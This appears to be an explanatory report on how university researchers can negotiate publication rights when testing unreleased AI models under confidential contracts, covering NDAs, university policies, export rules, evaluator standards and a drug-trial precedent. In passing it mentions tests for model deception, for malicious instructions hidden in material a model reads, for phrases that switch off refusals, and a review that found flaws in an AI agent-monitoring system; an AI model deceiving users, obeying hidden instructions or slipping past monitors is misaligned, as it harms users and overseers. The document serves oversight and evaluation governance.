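# Academic publication norms and confidential pre-release testing of AI models

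## How pre-release testing works and what academic publishing requires

Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, is the testing of an AI model by outsiders before the public can use it. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests the developer's models or safety practices. During a testing window of a few days or weeks, the evaluator can use the unreleased model to check whether it would help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get round them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has given outsiders early access since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic and Google also bring in outside testers.

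Developers submit to outside evaluation largely by choice. No law requires it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union only recommends it to large developers. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI do commit to it, provided they can find a qualified evaluator. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, companies' reasons for taking part include checking their own findings and gaining expertise they lack.

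Nearly all pre-release testing takes place under confidential contracts. A university researcher who signs one takes on duties that conflict with their ordinary duties, because academic science depends on publication.

### A test from invitation to public report

Developers decide who can test a model before its release. Most evaluators never receive early access and test the same public product as everyone else, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field whose 48 authors include staff of several evaluators. Developers usually choose the few exceptions themselves, but in December 2024 OpenAI also held an open call, *Early access for safety testing*, which invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next models. Applicants filled in a form about their research and experience, with links to earlier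 papers and code, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*.

Outside assessors then sign a contract with the developer. At OpenAI, this is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from revealing information the company marks as confidential. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay every assessor, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what assessors publish. Unusually, OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. Brundage and colleagues describe most such agreements as one-off deals whose terms outsiders rarely see.

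A university researcher may also need permission from the university. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) follows a request at one US university whose policy told staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda had won a workspace for her research team from an AI company and asked whether they could use it. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automatic ticket. This was a single request about ordinary academic access to AI tools, but a university would presumably give a confidential contract for an unreleased model at least as much scrutiny, and a testing period could begin and end within eighteen days.

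Once the paperwork is done, the evaluator usually gets access to a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, and tests it by sending prompts through a programming interface and reading the responses. Some evaluators get more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safety measures, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The checkpoint may differ from the released product. Google's outside testers worked on an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the final candidate, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate earlier results.

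The evaluator then reports to the developer. Google paid its testers for their time, and they gave the company their analyses along with the raw prompts and responses. Testing can lead to changes at this stage. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and developers then fixed.

On release day the developer publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card may mention the outside test, though perhaps with little detail. Brundage and colleagues found that many cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and leave out their methods, and that Google DeepMind typically does not name them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, names Gray Swan, a company that tested the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.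 System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published this one on 3 September and amended it on three later dates that month, once to correct scores from a health evaluation that it had misconfigured.

Sometimes the evaluator also publishes a report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* on an OpenAI model, a short public summary with a link to the full assessment. The model beat every earlier one on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. For people outside the developer, such a report is often the only detailed account of the test by those who ran it.

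### Who does the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred dedicated staff worldwide. The best-known evaluators are specialised organisations, most of them nonprofits: METR measures how much work an AI system can do on its own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio covers biology. Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Gray Swan work in the same market. In September 2026 Anthropic added the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work as embedded evaluators, testing from inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

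Governments also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

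There is very little record of university groups testing AI models before release. Academics can do the work, as Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR. But when evaluators set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, only one of its eight founding members was a university group, Princeton's HAL, and membership does not show that a group has tested an unreleased model.

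The clearest documented case came from OpenAI's open call. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report testing a beta version of the model at Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain. Their existing tool, ASTRAL, uses one language model to write prompts that a safe model should refuse and another to judge the tested model's answers. Between 21 and 29 January 2025 they ran 10,080 prompts, read the small number of answers that the judge flagged as unsafe or uncertain, and confirmed 87 as unsafe. A third of the 87 came from the controversial topics and politics category in the newer batch of prompts, which ASTRAL had written partly from that month's news. OpenAI (2025) dated its o3-mini system card 31 January, two days after the last tests.

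The group's paper came out the same month, with a replication package so others could inspect the work. The paper reports that OpenAI's interface blocked 4,491 of the prompts, about 45 per cent, as violations of its usage policy, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these as safe outcomes, so they measured the model together with a filter they did not control. They could not tell whether OpenAI would keep the filter after release, and recommended that the company rerun the blocked prompts if it did not. They acknowledge that o3-mini may have seemed safer than OpenAI's earlier models because of the filter.

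This case is a mild version of the problem. OpenAI described the programme as "not a replacement" for its formal testing. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) did not give the company the right to approve publications, though its general business terms also applied. Evaluators who sign NDAs and get deeper access work under tighter rules. No comparable account by a university group has surfaced.

### What academic publishing is for

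Academic science gives credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. This credit, called priority, is a large part of why scientists hurry to publish. If a researcher has to keep a finding confidential, another group can reach the same result on the public model a month later and publish first, leaving the researcher's paper with much less credit.

Journals normally require peer review, as do the conferences that serve the same purpose in computer science. An editor or conference chair sends the manuscript to specialists, who check whether the methods support the conclusions and may ask for more experiments or recommend rejection. The process is slow, and reviewers can only assess what they are shown. If the authors are not allowed to disclose their prompts or which version of the model they tested, reviewers have to take the central facts on trust.

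Many journals and conferences also ask authors to share their data and code so that other groups can repeat the study, which is how science catches mistakes, flukes and occasional fraud. Sharing matters more for tests of AI models than for most studies. Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in the model version or interface settings can substantially change the results, and that missing details can make independent verification nearly impossible. Tests of unreleased models are even harder to repeat, because a group that tries after launch may be testing a different model. Anyone who reruns the Spanish prompts today has this problem, because the beta was a temporary service and its filter may have been removed when it ended.

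Government evaluators have adopted some of the same norms. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to replicate it. Openness also protects the public from having to rely on the developer's word. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the technologist Rumman Chowdhury criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing does little to solve this problem for the public if only the developer sees the results.

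Academic careers also depend on publication. Doctoral students in the sciences often build their theses out of papers, and examiners have to be able to read the thesis. Hiring committees judge applicants largely by what they have published, as do the committees that grant tenure, the permanent post that young professors in North America must earn within several years to keep their jobs. A confidential report to a company counts for little in any of these decisions. By contrast, a nonprofit evaluator knows what work its employees have done and can post their reports on its own website without waiting for a journal. The record of nonprofits under NDAs is therefore only partly relevant to universities, because it can show whether a developer let a report appear but not whether a doctoral student could have used it to graduate.

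### Why developers want confidentiality

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is commercial timing. Pre-release testing happens before the developer has announced how good the model is or, often, that it exists. A paper or a stray remark from an evaluator could reveal the release date and some of the results to competitors early.

Trade secrets are a weightier concern. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, report that companies fear leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model. Each evaluator's account also gives hackers another set of credentials to steal. Google supported the project and staff of AI companies took part in its workshops, so the report reflects the developers' view fairly closely. But Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, also call many details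 that bear on safety "legitimately confidential". Confidentiality can also improve testing. OpenAI says it uses NDAs so that it can show evaluators information it would otherwise keep to itself, and testers who know more about a model can test it better.

A third reason is that testers find flaws that remain open until someone fixes them. If an evaluator discovers a phrase that switches off a model's refusals and publishes it before the developer has a fix, anyone who wants to misuse the model can use it. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the company first and the public later. Drawing on that experience, Brundage and colleagues see value in a private period for repairs but want the findings to become public eventually.

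Some details are dangerous to publish even when there is no flaw left to fix. Testing whether a model can assist with a biological weapon may produce many information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. SecureBio's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test reports that one variant of the model identified a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a malicious actor would find it inconvenient. That wording reveals a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising its Canadian counterpart's advice, calls this practice "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related test data and ways of defeating safeguards. The advice is also meant to keep test questions out of the training data of future models. Arrieta and colleagues raise the same problem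 with published safety benchmarks, since a model that has learned the questions can pass without being any safer.

Some of these reasons last longer than others. A release date no longer needs protecting once the model is out, and a flaw matters much less once the developer has fixed it, but a trade secret or instructions for making a pathogen can stay sensitive for years. So a developer usually has a stronger case for delaying a paper than for suppressing it. Other motives are less creditable. Developers want to avoid bad press, and evaluators who want to be invited to the next test have some reason to soften bad findings. Brundage and colleagues accept that information hazards justify some omissions from public reports, but judge that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all of them.

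A university researcher and a developer can agree that a test is worth doing and still disagree about timing, contract terms and how to handle dangerous findings. The developer's release schedule sets the pace of the test, but careful experiments and peer review need more time than it allows. The developer also usually drafts the contract, and its terms can determine whether a paper appears at all and what it may include. Dangerous findings cause the hardest of the three conflicts, because the researcher may agree that a finding is too dangerous to publish and still not want the company whose product is at fault to make that decision.

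## Negotiating the right to publish before testing begins

A university researcher has the most influence over publication before anyone signs the contract. At most research universities, an office for sponsored research or industry contracts negotiates for the institution and applies publication rules that the researcher cannot waive. A researcher offered early access therefore has to negotiate with both the company and the university, and both negotiations go faster if the researcher already knows which terms each side tends to refuse.

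### From a full veto to a courtesy copy

The strictest clause forbids the evaluator to publish anything about the test without the developer's written consent, so the developer can block publication by not replying. The evaluator may be unable to say that the test took place. Later work on the public version of the model also becomes risky, since the developer could argue that the work draws on confidential results.

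A milder version of the clause applies only to "confidential information". Reuters, which had seen one such contract, reported in October 2026 that AI companies already use this wording with some of the firms that evaluate their models. The clause's effect depends almost entirely on how the contract defines the term. If confidential information means the documents the developer handed over, evaluators can publish nearly everything they found. If it means anything they learn during the test, it includes the results, and the clause amounts to a full veto. Reuters did not report how the contract it saw defined the term.

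Under an approval right, the developer reads the finished text and can stop its publication. The evaluator at least writes expecting to publish, and can publish any version that both sides accept. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it reviews and approves what its assessors publish. The developer rarely needs to refuse, because it can ask for softer wording or a delay instead, and readers of the final report cannot tell how much the developer changed. An academic paper, unlike a nonprofit's report, also has to pass peer review. Reviewers usually ask for changes, so the developer would have to approve the paper again after each round, and could end up with a say in how the authors answer their reviewers.

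A redaction right is narrower. The developer can remove specified kinds of information from a report but cannot otherwise stop its publication. The researcher keeps the conclusions, the account of the methods and any evidence that falls outside the list. How much the developer can remove depends on how long the list is and who decides whether a passage belongs on it. It also matters whether the evaluator can publish a redaction statement, which says whether the developer removed material and whether that material mattered to the conclusions. Some evaluators have given up the right to publish one. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and gave the company a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had agreed to publish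 only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. A developer can also use a redaction right to remove most of the evidence while leaving the conclusions intact, as happened to a METR report on Anthropic that November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

With a comment clause, the developer sees the draft for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and can point out errors or sensitive passages, but the evaluator decides what to change and can publish everything. A comment period also has some scientific value, because the developer knows things that the evaluator may not, such as whether it changed the model halfway through the test. The clause goes wrong when it has no deadline or when the clock restarts with every new draft. It can also fail less visibly, if the evaluator accepts every suggestion in the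 hope of another invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

The least restrictive clause requires researchers only to notify the developer, which may mean just sending a copy of the paper on the day it is published. This shifts most of the risk to the developer and the public. The developer may have no time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and a researcher who accidentally included a trade secret may not learn of the mistake until a lawyer contacts them. Researchers under this clause are in nearly the same position as anyone who tests the public product. A developer has little reason to offer these terms for a model it has not announced.

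Few contracts contain just one of these clauses. A generous publication clause can come with a general NDA that makes all non-public information confidential for five years, and the researcher must then find out which one prevails. The Spanish universities that tested o3-mini were in a similar position because OpenAI's general business terms applied alongside its early access terms. A researcher should read the definition of confidential information before the publication clause, because the definition usually determines how much the clause lets them publish.

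### What a university can sign

Stanford University's *Openness in Research*, one of the more detailed policies, bars research contracts that would stop the university from disclosing the contract's existence, the sponsor's identity, the general nature of the work or the results. It makes an exception for confidential information supplied by an outsider, and accepts a short delay while the outsider checks that the manuscript does not reveal it. The outsider must work quickly, identify the particular sentences at issue and promise not to obstruct publication for any other reason. According to the policy, the purpose is to protect data, not to shield the source from results it considers damaging. Stanford also allows a sponsor up to 90 days to comment on manuscripts or deal with patents, provided there is no reason at the start to expect the sponsor to suppress the work or impose substantive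 changes.

These rules exclude both the consent clause and the approval right. They allow a comment period of up to 90 days and a redaction right limited to information the developer supplied. The ban on secret contracts is easier to overlook, but it matters because developers often want to hide that a test is happening. Stanford could not agree to conceal the contract, but the two sides could probably agree to disclose a testing agreement with the company without naming the model.

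As a general policy, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does not undertake research on its campus if it would need a sponsor's permission to publish the results, whether the sponsor is a government or a company. It allows exceptions only in very rare cases, where the work is crucial to its educational mission and the exception is necessary for the national good. A contract that lets an AI developer approve or reject publication therefore fails this rule, even if the developer promises to answer within a day. The developer can still be given a period to comment before publication, although MIT's contract negotiators will still care about its length.

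Under the University of California's principles for agreements with outside parties, no agreement may limit researchers' ability to share their methods and results in a timely manner. Protecting methods as well as results matters for AI testing because a developer might be willing to let a researcher publish the scores while keeping the test settings and model version confidential.

All three institutions are large American research universities, and not all universities share their rules. Some accept restricted research, often in separate laboratories. MIT's rule covers its campus but not Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre it runs elsewhere.

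#### The fundamental research exclusion

American universities also have a legal reason to resist publication restrictions. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control the export of goods, software and technical knowledge with both military and civilian uses. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Without an exemption, a laboratory with students from a dozen countries could need government licences for ordinary work.

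Section 734.8 of the regulations contains the exemption, which universities call the fundamental research exclusion. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research is not subject to the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

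Two kinds of sponsor review leave the exclusion in place:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily
- a review solely to make sure that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor furnished to the researchers

Researchers are no longer free to publish if they give someone else the right to approve the paper, or to keep the results confidential because they are commercially valuable. Their findings then fall back under the regulations. The State Department's separate rules on arms contain a similar exclusion for accredited American universities, and a university also loses it by accepting restrictions on publishing its results.

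The word "furnished" is hard to apply to AI testing, where it is often unclear who produced the information. If a developer gives a researcher a document about how it trained the model, the developer furnished that document and can check that the paper does not reveal it. If the researcher then discovers that the model can write working malware, that finding is a result of the research, and a developer with the right to delete it is restricting the research itself. The model's responses are harder to classify, because the developer built the system but the researcher's prompts produced the text. The regulation predates such cases, so a university's lawyers would have to decide how it applies. The safest course is to state in the contract that the model's responses count as results.

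The exclusion covers only the results of the research, not controlled technology that the developer supplies for the test. If a researcher withholds part of the results, that part becomes subject to the regulations, even if the developer never asked the researcher to withhold it. Someone who keeps a dangerous biological finding private may therefore have to check who in the laboratory can see it.

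Losing the exclusion does not make a test illegal, and much technology needs no licence for most countries. But the university has to establish whether it needs a licence before foreign students or co-authors can see the results. If it does, getting one normally takes weeks, which is longer than most testing windows.

### The terms evaluators have asked for

Independent evaluators began writing down their own minimum terms in late 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates the behaviour of AI systems and that founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The conditions cover the access and resources an evaluator needs (including a minimum testing time), conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods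 and results, and the protection of sensitive information. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it meets each part. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up of its public reports. The developer sees a report in advance and can identify confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes. SecureBio also decides for itself which information hazards to withhold, using advice from academics, civil society and governments and a list of biological topics that models should refuse to discuss. Developers cannot have results removed to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

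On publication alone, SecureBio's terms are close to what Stanford accepts for confidential information from an outsider. A university contract could borrow most of them, but they don't specify how long the developer may take to read the draft, and university negotiators would want to settle that.

AEF-1 has also been criticized, mostly for its conflict-of-interest rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist item on evaluation staff covers those who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, but not those who have just left such a company or are discussing a job there. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing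 interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held.

Bak-Coleman's examples are specific, and the employment question does have a gap. The standard also contains a general duty to disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which he quotes, and a job offer from the company under test would seem to fall under it. His complaint is that no specific question prompts the evaluator to think of such an offer. University researchers must also meet the journal's own rules, so a completed AEF-1 form is not enough for a submission to *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman's other main concern, that the hope of future access can influence a current report, applies to both universities and nonprofits, and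 no contract clause removes it entirely.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier essay by Bak-Coleman, traces close funding and staff ties between many of the Forum's twelve members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has financed much work on AI risk. These ties are relevant to how far readers should trust the members' findings, but they don't make the publication terms the members ask for any less useful to a university.

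#### The open letter of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at AI companies, and the heads of other companies soon endorsed the idea. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum responded with its second set of demands, an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and many university professors.

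The signatories set out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and companies should help by narrowing their NDAs. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or cutting off their funding. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

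The signatories ask for the publication of both findings and evidence. The only restriction they accept is "a time-limited redaction process" to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

The parties would need to settle several things in that sentence before putting it in a contract. "Time-limited" most naturally means that the developer has a deadline for proposing redactions, but it could also mean that the redactions expire. Scientists would benefit from the second meaning too, since they could publish the redacted material once a trade secret had lost its value. The signatories do not give a number of days or say who decides whether an interest is critical when the two sides disagree.

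The list of protected interests also goes further than the fundamental research exclusion allows. An American university can let a sponsor check for its own proprietary information without losing the exclusion, but Section 734.8 makes no similar allowance for a company that wants to delete a result on grounds of public safety. The university could avoid the problem by making that decision itself. The letter is about people who work inside companies for months, while a university group with ten days of remote access has a different relationship with the developer. The signatories acknowledge this and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

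### What the developers offered

Amodei's September proposal included a right for outside evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters anonymously that, in private, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The companies were worried about trade secrets, particularly about evaluators taking them to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

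Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

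Much of the story holds up after the companies' replies. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking one kind of control but described another. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies guard as intellectual property often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also fits poorly with the summer review in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Both nonprofits said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

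#### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic published its terms as a system of three tiers, which Reuters described as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
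| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's six staff in the third tier have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said publicly that it cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they removed. The redaction categories are separate from the limits on what METR can see, and a researcher offered such terms should ask for both in writing.

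This access requires binding agreements and keeping the team's work separate from colleagues. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A nonprofit can organise itself that way, but it would be harder for a doctoral student, who could not discuss the work at a group meeting, or perhaps with their supervisor, unless the university included those people in the restricted team.

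The upper two tiers do fairly well against AEF-1 and the open letter. Their evaluators control their own conclusions and can tell readers when they object to a redaction. Anthropic's terms fall short mainly on evidence, which the letter's signatories wanted released along with the findings, with redactions only to protect critical interests. First-tier evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish, even though Anthropic itself listed the freedom to publish as one of four conditions that outside evaluators of advanced models must meet, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access.

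SecureBio is in that tier even though its published principles give it control over its public reports. It needs approval to publish its current work for Anthropic, a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. This may be compatible with the principles, which cover tests of models rather than reviews of documents. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

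Anthropic has not named a university in any tier, so its terms for universities can only be inferred. A university group would probably start as a new evaluator, and Anthropic reserves the right to approve what new evaluators publish. Stanford and MIT cannot accept that condition, so their groups could not join at that level to earn the less restrictive terms they could accept. Established nonprofits could accept restrictive contracts early on and negotiate better ones later.

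A university could try to get round this by asking the developer for shallow access with full publication rights. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model and reads the answers learns few trade secrets, so the developer has less to protect by controlling the paper. OpenAI's early access programme came close to this arrangement with the Spanish group, which saw little beyond the model's responses. Anthropic's tiers instead give evaluators more freedom to publish as their access increases, so those who learn least have the fewest rights.

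#### OpenAI's agreements in November

OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have access to unreleased models, training data and internal staff, among other things, depending on the needs of each evaluation. How much they will publish also varies. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish what it discovers.

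The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's announced terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

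The agreement also has a less familiar restriction, which bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. University researchers who interview staff as part of a test would want to know about such a clause before designing the study, since they might be unable to publish their best evidence.

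The newsletter's author welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's publication terms, however, are more open than OpenAI's 2025 practice of approving what assessors published. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of several AI companies signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but the one-page accord does not explain how evaluators should work or what they can publish.

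### A restrictive clause, rewritten

The following example is illustrative. Neither version comes from a real contract, and a university's lawyers would certainly change the wording. The developer's draft has a single sentence on publication:

> The Evaluator shall not publish or disclose the Results, or any other information relating to the Model, without the Developer's prior written consent.

A university with rules like Stanford's could not sign this. It could probably sign something like the version below, which still protects the developer's secrets:

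> 1. The University may publish the methods and results of the test and disclose that this agreement exists and who the parties are.
> 2. "Confidential Information" means information that the Developer supplies for the test and marks in writing as confidential. It does not include the Model's responses to the University's prompts, or the University's data, analysis and conclusions.
> 3. The Model's name, existence and release date are Confidential Information until the Developer announces the Model, or until 90 days after the test ends, whichever comes first.
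> 4. The University will send the Developer the manuscript 30 days before first submitting it. Within those 30 days the Developer may comment and identify specific sentences that disclose Confidential Information. If the Developer does not reply in time, the University may submit the manuscript.
> 5. The University will remove any Confidential Information that the Developer identifies. The Developer may not require any other change. If the parties disagree about a sentence, an independent expert whom they named in advance will decide within 14 days.
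> 6. The University may state publicly that it removed material, what kind of material it was, and how the removal affects the conclusions.
> 7. The University will promptly tell the Developer about any flaw it finds in the Model's safeguards. The University alone will decide whether to delay or shorten its published account of the flaw.

The 90-day limit in the third paragraph is there in case the developer never releases the model, because a clause that postponed the paper until launch would then postpone it forever. The fifth paragraph fills a gap in the open letter by naming someone to settle disputes. The last paragraph leaves decisions about dangerous findings to the university, partly so that the developer reviews the paper only for its own proprietary information. The university's export control office would still need to confirm that the arrangement, especially the temporary secrecy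 about the model's existence, preserves the fundamental research exclusion.

This clause delays the researcher by about a month. If the Spanish team had signed it and sent OpenAI a finished manuscript on the day testing ended, the team could not have submitted the paper before 28 February, whereas it actually published in January.

A developer would probably object most to the second paragraph. The chain of thought of an unreleased model can reveal something about how the company trained it, and competitors could use large numbers of responses to train their own models. One compromise would be to treat the raw chain of thought as information the developer supplied, which the researcher could describe and count but not reproduce. The researcher could still publish the scores, the ordinary answers and the conclusions. Reviewers would lose some of their ability to check the work, but much less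 than under a ban on publishing any responses.

These terms would be hard to agree after an invitation arrives, when the testing window may be a week away. A university that expects such offers could negotiate a master agreement on publication with a developer in advance, then add a page for each test with the dates, the model and the kind of access. The lawyers would have to negotiate the publication terms only once. The developer would also find out, before it had a model to launch, whether the university was willing to work with it.

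## What publication clauses have done in industry-funded medical research

Medical schools have run drug trials under contract for decades, and some of the publication clauses they have signed closely resemble those AI developers have sought. Few outsiders have seen an AI testing contract, but researchers have examined hundreds of trial documents and surveyed the universities that agree to them. In the best-known case, both sides expected the study to favour the sponsor.

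### The Synthroid case

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little. By the 1980s it dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that rival products were not equivalent. According to Drummond Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, the manufacturer approached Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 1987 to prove that claim. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, dates the approach to March 1986. Dong had recently published a comparison that favoured Synthroid, so she looked like a safe choice.

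In May 1988 Dong signed a contract with the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories. It set out the experiment and the statistical methods in detail, made "data obtained by the investigator" confidential, and barred publication without the company's written consent. The University of California's rules forbade this restriction and gave sponsors at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if they wanted to file a patent. But until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to review such contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

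Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women four levothyroxine products, including Synthroid, in random order for six weeks each. By the end of 1990 they had found that all four were bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the drug from each at about the same rate. They calculated that switching patients from Synthroid to the other products could save $356 million a year.

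Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed deficiencies, including a failure to follow procedures the protocol had never required, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. Dong's team made numerous changes to the manuscript to satisfy Boots, which in effect had a veto and unlimited time to comment.

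The team sent the paper to *JAMA* in April 1994. Five reviewers read it, and the journal set publication for 25 January 1995. On 13 January Dong withdrew it, citing impending legal action by Boots. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw the paper and said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was selling its drug business, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Boots executives had invoked the clause when publication could have hurt the sale. The company denied threatening to sue. BASF bought the business that March for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll.

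Company employees then published Dong's data. Their 16-page article did not acknowledge the researchers who did the study, and reached the opposite conclusion after adjusting for patients' baseline hormone levels. Dong's team had rejected that adjustment, partly because it produced negative hormone values. The article's lead author was an associate editor of the journal that published it.

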